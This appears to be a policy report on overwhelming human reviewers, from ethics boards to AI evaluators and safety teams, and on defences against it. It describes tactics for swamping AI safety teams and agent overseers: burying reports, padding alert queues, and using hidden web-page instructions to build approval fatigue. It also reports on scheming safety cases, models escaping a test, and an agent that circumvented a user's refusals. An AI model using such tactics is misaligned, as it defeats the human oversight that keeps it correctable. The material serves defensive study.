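Applicants to an ethics board give their names and usually belong to the institution, which makes it impractical to flood the board with anonymous applications. They also gain nothing from delay, because they may not start until the board approves. The effect of a reviewer's silence can differ even within one drug trial. A company may generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects, but it still needs an ethics board's approval.

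A shallow review could help an applicant with a risky study, though. For many low-risk studies, a single experienced member can grant approval, but only the full board can refuse it. Approving is therefore quicker than refusing, as it is for patent examiners. An applicant might hope that tired members would miss one alarming sentence in a 400-page plan. This is an inference from patent examiners' behaviour. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent a fictitious study of a surgical gel to three commercial ethics boards. Two rejected it and one approved it, so an applicant may find it easier to look for a lenient board than to wear down a strict one.

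There is better evidence that review boards can be overloaded by accident. In 1998 the US health department's inspector general concluded that boards were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. At the boards in that inquiry, new studies had risen by an average of 42% over five years. The figure is too old to show how busy boards are now, but it shows that boards were short of time well before machine-written text.

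In 2009, the FDA described a closer parallel to document dumping. Companies running trials at many hospitals were sending each hospital's board individual reports of patients who had fallen ill, often with no analysis of whether the drug was the cause. The agency warned that this volume made it harder for boards to protect patients, and advised companies to send fewer reports with more explanation. The companies were trying to comply with the rules, so the overload was incidental, but a company that wanted to hide a worrying pattern could have sent the same reports.

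Outsiders would seldom notice if a board began to skim the studies it reviews. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, and found that the health department's research protection office made only three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA inspected more boards, but only a small share of them.

### Financial auditors

An auditor does not have to read everything a client sends. She chooses a sample of transactions to test and can ask banks and customers to confirm balances directly. Delay hurts the client more than it hurts her, because she can decline to give an opinion if the client withholds what she needs or makes it unusable, and that would leave a listed company in serious trouble with its regulator and investors.

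An outside auditor is most vulnerable near the filing deadline. The largest American listed companies must file their annual reports within 60 days of the end of their financial year. A client could hold back a complicated set of contracts until the last week and then send them all at once, hoping the auditor would accept management's summary. She could refuse to sign, but that would anger a client who pays her firm, and she might have no proof that anything was wrong.

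The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the U.S. audit regulator, reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier, the firm had signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence for some part of it. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. The figures also don't distinguish cases where the client sent too much material from cases where the auditor did too little work.

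### Reviewing one safety case

Outside evaluators of AI models have neither an auditor's legal position nor a standard list of things to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) records how long such work takes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a grasp of its own situation, and that tests indicated it lacked at least one.

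Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, to produce one round of criticism of one public document. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition. They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers judged that the tests were only weak evidence that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

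The reviewers spent much of their time making up for missing material. DeepMind had not supplied an account of how the model might cause harm, so they built their own. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing parts before spending more time on it. The power to send back an unfit file would also help against a bloated one, provided the reviewer can tell early that it is unfit.

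Barrett and colleagues also warned that AI systems' output "may exceed realistic human review capacity". They argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight of the model's work, but they did not measure how much the overseers could read. Outsiders who go inside a company to examine its models' actions face the same mass of output, although the warning was not about outsiders reading a safety case.

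### Six people inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One reason, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), was that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance.

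An assessment METR published three weeks later gives a sense of what a small team can do. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours of work, assuming 40-hour weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

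The published limits on this work came from too little information. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Lorica (2026) added in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. No AI company is publicly known to have tried to overwhelm an evaluator with documents, and a company has less need to do so if it can redact evidence or refuse to provide it.

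In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, one of the outside groups that investigated, went through thousands of logs, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). If there were 5,000 logs and each took ten minutes to read, the reading would take more than 800 hours, about three quarters of the time METR spent on the whole Anthropic assessment.

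Software can do much of that reading. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. This let the reviewers get through more material, but some of their review capacity came from the company under review. If Anthropic withdrew that help, they would have just as much to read, with fewer tools. And if its model consistently missed some kind of problem, the analysis might miss it too.

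Reviewers who read a short document closely can still catch mistakes they might miss in a longer one. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined one section of an Anthropic risk report and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. For an earlier report, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The right to ask questions helps a small team because the company then has to do part of the searching.

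SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before the October announcement, that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. Gyges is right about authority, which matters more than staffing if the company turns hostile. Anthropic likens the arrangement to examiners stationed inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. An evaluator who runs out of time can't stop a release and can only tell the public what she didn't check.

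Even so, a small team can reach an independent view on a narrow question. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI took a narrower approach. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will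 study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Narrow tasks make the work manageable. Apollo will examine four claims, such as whether training gave models a reason to undermine their safeguards. If all six people work full time, they will have 24 person-months, or six for each claim. That is 50% more than Barrett and colleagues had for an entire safety case, but Apollo will have training data, test results and monitoring records to review, while Barrett and colleagues had only a published document.

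But a company that sets narrow tasks also decides what the assessors won't see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, and this process could also take a lot of time.

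Assessors would gain most from being free to choose their own samples. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR sets its own priorities within that run. If a model misbehaves in one record out of a thousand, someone who reads 3,000 random records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At ten minutes per record, the reading takes 500 hours, whether the run produced a million records or a billion.

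Random sampling works much less well for rare behaviour. To have about a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million records, an assessor would have to read three million. A company could also make the behaviour harder to find by adding harmless records. If this doubled the total, the assessor would have to read twice as many to keep the same chance. She can avoid this if she can identify the padding or search for the behaviour directly, but that requires some idea of what she is looking for.

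### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has far stronger powers than any private evaluator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models, demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). The Commission has also faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

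The review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. At that rate, the unit's 36 people could complete 108 reviews a year if they did nothing else, which is probably enough to review every leading model once. If companies sent files that took ten times as long to review, the unit could complete about 11.

The office can't control some of what it receives. Makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. Those that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also agreed to send the office a safety report on each such model by the time they release it. For the worst disruptions to critical infrastructure, they promised a first incident report within two days. A company might report every minor failure out of caution, much as drug companies sent ethics boards every illness, or to hide a serious failure among trivial ones.

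The AI Office has more control over its own requests. It sent its first formal ones on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. The law lets the Commission fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. An accurate answer that is far too long would not obviously break that rule. It could still help the company by slowing the office down, because a model normally stays on the market until the office acts.

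The complaint published so far is again about receiving too little information. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

### Complaint forms and whistleblower lines

A regulator that otherwise controls its intake usually keeps one channel open to anyone. The AI Office has a complaint form that, like a public consultation, is open to any person or organisation. It also has a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models and a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI companies. AI Founders expects complaints to drive most enforcement while the office is small. If so, whoever files the most complaints could take up the office's time and also influence which companies it investigates.

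At the 12p apiece assumed in the cost models, 10,000 machine-written complaints would cost £1,200. If the evaluation unit handled them at half an hour each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about four weeks' work for all 36 people in the unit. The AI Act requires authorities to take complaints into account but not to decide each one, so the office could probably group them or set weak ones aside. It would have more trouble with a few hundred complaints that each made a different and plausible technical allegation.

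A few senders can account for much of what an agency receives, as at the US Education Department's civil rights office. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent over 14,000 of them. These figures are not evidence that either person wanted to exhaust the agency.

Whistleblower tips are harder to screen than ordinary complaints. The office can't simply ask the company whether an allegation is true, because the question might expose the person who made it. It may also be unable to demand proof of employment if that person wants to stay anonymous. Each plausible tip takes careful work, so an attacker needs fewer of them to exhaust the staff. A genuine tip matters more to a closed body than to an open one, since it may be the only way to learn about a document the company never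 sent.

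## Safety teams inside AI companies

Outside evaluators examine what an AI company agrees to show them, but the company's own safety staff receive material from many sources. Users report harmful answers, and researchers describe ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. Companies that pay for such findings also get bug bounty submissions, the kind of report that overwhelmed curl. Automated filters flag suspicious conversations for a person to check, and safety tests of each new model produce transcripts that someone should read before release. AI agents that write code or run experiments also ask permission to delete files or send data elsewhere. The engineer running the agent usually answers these requests, so people outside the safety team do some of the oversight.

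Outsiders' reports are only one source of this volume, and a company can restrict the form or address used to send them. Alerts and test transcripts come from the company's own products, so they increase as it gains users and releases models more often. The newest source is the work of AI agents. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, wrote that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that large software organisations were already short of reviewers before agents arrived. Outsiders' reports are the easiest source for an attacker to add to, but the other sources would grow even without an attacker.

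### A threat model that leaves out attention

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines how someone might attack the people who oversee AI. The paper, by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg, treats human oversight as if it were a computer application and looks for its weak points.

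They first drew a diagram of how information moves between an AI system, its users, the overseers, the overseers' software, their managers and an outside advisory board. They then listed the ways into the system and what needed protecting. To find threats, they used STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing (using a false identity), tampering, repudiation (forbidden operations that the system fails to track), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized rights). Finally, they proposed countermeasures.

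One list of the assets to protect in human oversight of AI has nine entries. Two are concrete assets, namely the overseers' login details and data about users. Three more are confidentiality, integrity and availability, the usual goals of computer security. The remaining four are conditions for effective oversight: overseers must understand the AI system, be able to intervene in it, control their own actions and have the right motives.

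The part on denial of service concerns computers and networks. An attacker could flood the overseers' software with requests, use a bug to shut it down, or cut the connection between the overseers and an AI system running elsewhere. The overseers would then lose their decision support or their power to intervene. Ditz and colleagues recommend monitoring network traffic, distinguishing people from bots, and filtering.

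The appendices do not extend denial of service to the overseers' attention. A summary table lists the AI system and the oversight software as targets, but not the overseers. A worked example set in an eye clinic covers only network floods and ransomware.

The model already has the elements it needs to cover attention exhaustion. In the diagram, users can send reports straight to the overseers, and Ditz and colleagues mention that fatigue can weaken an overseer's control over her own actions. But they don't list the reporting channel as an entry point or the overseers' time as an asset, and none of their countermeasures limits how much one person has to read. As with the automated comments that Regulations.gov accepts, a volume of false reports too small to strain a network could still be far more than the overseers have time to read. Ditz and colleagues call their list a starting point, so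 a company that uses it could add this threat.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats human attention as one of the things an attacker can target, and warns that attackers may exploit approval fatigue where agents generate many small changes. According to Auth0, a company that sells login software, attempts to overwhelm human reviewers are among the threats to AI agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

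### Oversight saturation

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow. Every additional agent adds activity for the same reviewers to check. The reviewers begin to trust the output too much and stop forming their own view of the task, which psychologists call automation bias. Repeated approval requests make this worse by turning approval into a reflex, and over time reviewers may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

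Agents can also make each decision slower to review. When several share a task, the reasoning behind a decision is spread across their separate records, and a reviewer has to piece it together first. In Naito's terms, more agents can increase both the number of items and the time each one takes.

This overload is incidental, and the company itself causes it. Most of the evidence on how people respond to it comes from coding agents, whose makers can see what users click.

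### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading requests. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97 of them. OpenAI built an AI reviewer to answer such requests in place of the user. It approved 99.1% of them in a sample of the company's own traffic, although software does not get bored. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design,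 so the rejection rate for plans and the approval rate for requests measure different things.

A better test plants a request that deserves refusal. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

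The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment on code that was not theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. An engineer protecting her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default.

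Many users stop answering permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point either bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This is a small-scale form of exit, in which the user is still the assigned reviewer but no longer reviews. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it doesn't measure how often automatic approval causes none.

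Refusing can also create more work than approving, so approval is the quickest way to finish, as it is for patent examiners. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several of an AI agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. Others said they had given up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

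*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the overall direction of the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of limited attention than reading every command.

People who review agents' finished code also become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months in 2025 as they reviewed changes that agents proposed to open-source projects. They approved 28% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. They wrote 22% fewer comments per review, and the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers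 were not becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best fits this pattern. But the agents received updates during the year, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Better code would explain the extra approvals and shorter comments, but not the longer wait, which suggests a backlog. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes.

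All the subjects in this research were developers. Safety staff have more training and often see only what a filter has already selected, so they may be more careful. They may also miss more if real problems are rare in the material they review, as the experiments on alerts and rare targets suggest. No company appears to have published how many planted problems its safety team catches.

### A million reports nobody could use

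Child protection offers a measured example of automated alerts reaching human investigators. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

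More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, almost three quarters of the AI-related total, came from a single account, Amazon AI Services. They contained no usable information about an offender or a victim, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, so investigators could not act on them. NCMEC told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon replied that the way it obtained the data left it without the details investigators needed.

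The reports came from an automated scan of public web data that Amazon wanted to use to train AI models. Amazon reported the matches before having people check them. The check found that 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew 1,093,671 reports, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases. The volume also misled the public. A researcher at Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, explained that the "AI-related" label covered Amazon's reports even though none of them concerned AI-generated images.

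Roughly 400,000 AI-related reports came from other senders. According to a later count by NCMEC, more than 200,000 of those contained too little information to show how AI was involved, though some may still have identified an offender. The published figures do not show how many led to an investigation.

Amazon was trying to keep illegal images out of its training data, so this overload was also incidental. It probably did less damage than the number of reports would lead one to expect. All the reports came from one account, which made them easy to set aside, and they made up only about 5% of the 21.3 million the hotline received that year. NCMEC also reports that Amazon's submissions improved considerably in early 2026. Still, the case suggests that a badly tuned filter inside a company could send its safety team more false alarms than any outsider is likely to. The people who set the filter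 have little reason to make it more selective if someone else has to read the results.

### Whether anyone would flood a safety team

No deliberate flood against an AI company's safety team has been publicly documented. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company might not disclose an attack or might mistake it for ordinary junk. The table applies the six conditions of exposure from the cost models. Its entries are inferences from how these channels usually work.

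| Condition | Outsiders' reports | Alerts and test transcripts | Agents' requests for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open intake | Yes | Alerts yes, because anyone can use the product | Indirectly, through web pages and files the agent reads |
| Duty to answer each item | Seldom | No, staff can sample | Yes, or the agent stops |
| No cheap way to dismiss items | Partly | Partly | No, software can screen them |
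| Few reviewers, hard to replace | Yes | Yes | Usually one user per agent |
| Default outcome favours the attacker | Yes, once the model is on sale | Yes, if the launch date is fixed | No, the action waits |
| Free, anonymous sending | Mostly | Mostly, where accounts are free | Yes, if he can plant text |

Flooding a safety team would appeal most to someone who has found a way around a model's safeguards and wants to keep using that method. The model stays available until the company acts, so he benefits from each day the team takes to notice. He could bury another person's report of his method under reports of minor weaknesses, as an attacker might do to open-source maintainers. He could also use many accounts to hold conversations that look alarming but are harmless, filling the queue of alerts in which his own misuse would appear.

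Other attackers would gain little from overloading the safety team. A rival that wants to delay a launch cannot add anything to the company's private test results, and the team can leave public reports unread until after the launch. Someone who wants to embarrass the company can publish a flaw instead.

Flooding the person who supervises an agent also looks like wasted effort. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page that make an agent ask 50 harmless questions before a dangerous one. If users behaved like Anthropic's testers, the harmless questions would raise the chance that they approve the dangerous request from about 83% to 95%, so they would usually approve it anyway. Getting an agent to follow hidden instructions is the harder part. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, and fewer than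 one in a thousand did with the checks off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own AI reviewer on, 5.8% succeeded.

### Better defences, and pressure to ship

Safety teams also have defenses that a county clerk lacks. They can close a reporting form or read only a sample of the submissions, and they have some of the best AI models to help them read. They may also be able to hold back a release.

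Limiting incoming work is an effective defense against outsiders, but a safety team does not decide how many products the company launches or how many agents its engineers run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Each of these measures costs money or reduces output, so the safety team needs other departments to accept the loss.

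The power to hold back a release has a similar weakness. In the German threat model's diagram, managers rank above the overseers and give them instructions. If managers insist on a launch date, a safety team with too much to read will review less thoroughly, like any overloaded body with a fixed deadline. The team is much better protected if a release requires its written approval, provided managers do not overrule it when a competitor is about to launch.

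The evidence is strongest for using AI readers. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on, so volume alone did not make it less effective. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the sessions.

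The check still makes mistakes. Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. The check does not tire, but if its miss rate stays constant and the number of dangerous actions doubles, it will miss twice as many.

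Auto mode is a poor test of how a company behaves under commercial pressure because, by Anthropic's figures, it was both safer and more convenient than what users were doing. A harder test would be a case where careful reading would delay a product. Auto mode may also shift the overload to the people who review code. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Keener programmers may have adopted it first, but if auto mode caused even part of the increase, there is more code to review.

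## Defences that have been tried and what they cost

A defence against a flood of submissions may fail by leaving reviewers with as much to read as before, by keeping out people worth hearing, or by no longer working once the sender has a good language model. Governments responded to 56% of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They brought in AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction in 14 (17%) and redesigned part of the service in 13 (15%). Friction means any requirement that senders spend money or time, or prove their identity, before the body accepts a submission.

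These measures appear to have worked where governments used them, and Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to contain most future surges, as it did earlier ones. But nearly all their cases involve ordinary people, who may give up when a process gets harder. They acknowledge that friction may not deter an adversary and does little about submissions getting longer.

### Fees, blocks and identity checks

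The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. In 2013, Britain introduced much larger fees in its employment tribunals, charging claimants up to £1,200 to reach a hearing. Claims fell by roughly two thirds. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they kept people from enforcing their rights. The evidence before the court showed no rise in the share of claims that succeeded, though that share should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred hopeless claims.

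A filing fee costs an attacker the same per item no matter how good his AI is, but a company with enough at stake will pay it, and many countries forbid charging people who apply for welfare. When objections to property valuations surged, the Dutch government instead stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request. This made filing in bulk less profitable without charging homeowners who wanted to object themselves.

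Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on the national energy plan. A block takes minutes to set up, but people in the same office or university often share an address, so blocking it can shut out innocent senders. An attacker can also switch to other addresses, as Max Weiss's program did in Idaho. Puzzles meant to tell people from bots have also stopped working reliably.

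Identity checks are harder to get around. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend building it into the most exposed services. An official login would have stopped the contractors in the net neutrality case from attaching strangers' names to comments. It would also let a body limit how much each person sends. But it excludes people without the right documents, and someone who wants to criticise their employer's industry may stay silent if they have to give their name. An attacker can still recruit real people and have an AI write a different letter for each of them.

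### Making the sender's computer work

An older idea, proposed by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor in 1992, was to make a sender's computer solve a mathematical puzzle before sending each email. The puzzle would take several seconds to solve, but the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Someone who sent ten emails a day would never notice the delay, but a spammer who sent millions would need a great many computers.

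In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They also calculated how hard it would have to be to hold back spammers who stole processing time from hijacked computers. The two answers were similar. Records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

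Their objection is even stronger for a review board, because an attacker needs hundreds of items instead of millions. A processor core rents for a few pence an hour, so a ten-minute puzzle would add less than a penny to the 12p the attacker already spends on each submission. But an applicant with an old phone might wait much longer than ten minutes.

### arXiv's two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

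Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap clearly did not reduce the total. It may have slowed growth, though one month is far too little to tell. Submissions per day rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 in September to 1,360 in October, whereas doubling in two years works out at almost 3% a month.

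The cap applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. An attacker who wanted to send 200 papers a month would need 100 accounts, which is a serious obstacle only if arXiv verifies who holds them.

Some of the burden falls on honest researchers. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv was letting its volunteers' spare time determine how much science enters the record each month. She is right that the limit doesn't depend on how much good work people have done. But a scientist with a third paper can usually wait a month or post it elsewhere, whereas someone who missed a court deadline because of a similar cap could lose the case.

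Caps on submissions work best where the body already knows everyone who may submit. Roberto Calderoli alone filed 82 million amendments in Italy's Senate. A limit of 100 per member would have held all of its roughly 320 senators to a total of 32,000.

arXiv has other defences too. An author who submits a paper containing unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risks a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). Experts welcomed this penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). It also catches only careless people, because an attacker can have software check every reference first. For computer science surveys and position papers, arXiv relies on journals and conferences to have reviewed them already, as The Decoder explains.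 That saves its moderators work but leaves the reading to referees, who are also short of time.

### Making a person wait

A limit on the number of submissions does not limit their length, so Naito proposes a system that also accounts for how much work each one is likely to cause, without anyone judging its content.

Software first counts features that tend to make review slower. For a patent application these might be the number of pages, claims and cited references. It divides each count by the median for past applications and treats anything below the median as 1. In the simplest version, the score is the product:

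score = max(1, pages) × max(1, claims) × max(1, references)

An ordinary application scores 1, and one with twice the median on every measure scores 8. The medians come from a fixed period, preferably before AI writing became common, so that scores rise if applications all grow longer.

The institution also fixes how many hours its reviewers work, say 100 a week, and leaves unfinished files for the following week. Anyone may submit a limited number of ordinary files directly. For a file that exceeds the limit or scores too high, someone must wait at an office and show identification at the start and end of the wait. If the basic wait is two hours and the threshold score is 1, a file that scores 8 requires 16 hours, which the applicant can split into several visits. The applicant then receives a code to submit that one file.

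Naito would make senders wait rather than pay, because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have each day. A company can still pay others to wait. If the example board required two hours of waiting for each of an attacker's 200 extra items, he would have to hire people for 400 hours a month. At £15 an hour he would pay £6,000, compared with £24 for the text alone, and better AI would not reduce that amount. He would also have to trust the people he hired to keep the attack secret. But waiting is a weaker deterrent when a file is worth a lot to its sender. In Naito's own example, the file is worth 10,000 to the sender, waiting costs 30 an hour and the file's score doubles the wait, so the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter him.

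Patent offices provide some evidence on charging by features that can be counted, such as claims. The European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond the fifteenth, and applicants filed fewer claims after it introduced such fees in 2008, but they kept the breadth of their protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007, but withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

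In 100,000 simulated cases, Naito compared his full system with adding reviewers alone. Overload began after a median of five years with added reviewers alone and eight years with his system, a median gain of three years. If applicants learn to evade the score within about six years, the system does better in fewer than half the cases. Naito thinks they might learn to do so in one or two years, since a language model can easily rewrite a text to fit such limits.

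These figures depend on growth rates he assumed. Even so, half of all demand exceeds capacity in the tenth year with his system, compared with 82% without it. He does not recommend the waiting rooms as they stand, because they would be hardest on disabled people, poor people and people who live far away. His results best support his simpler advice, which is to start with verified limits per person and a fixed number of review hours, and to try them at journals and private platforms first.

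### Filters that discard submissions

Suppose the example board receives its usual 300 genuine items and 2,000 false ones, which cost the attacker £240. The board's filter catches 90% of the false items and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones. The board has 200 hours a month for reading and needs half an hour per item.

| Situation | Genuine items lost | False items left | Items to read | Hours needed |
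|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 1,150 |
| Filter catches 90% | 15 | 200 | 485 | 242.5 |
| Same filter, attacker sends 4,000 | 15 | 400 | 685 | 342.5 |
| Filter catches 99% | 15 | 20 | 305 | 152.5 |

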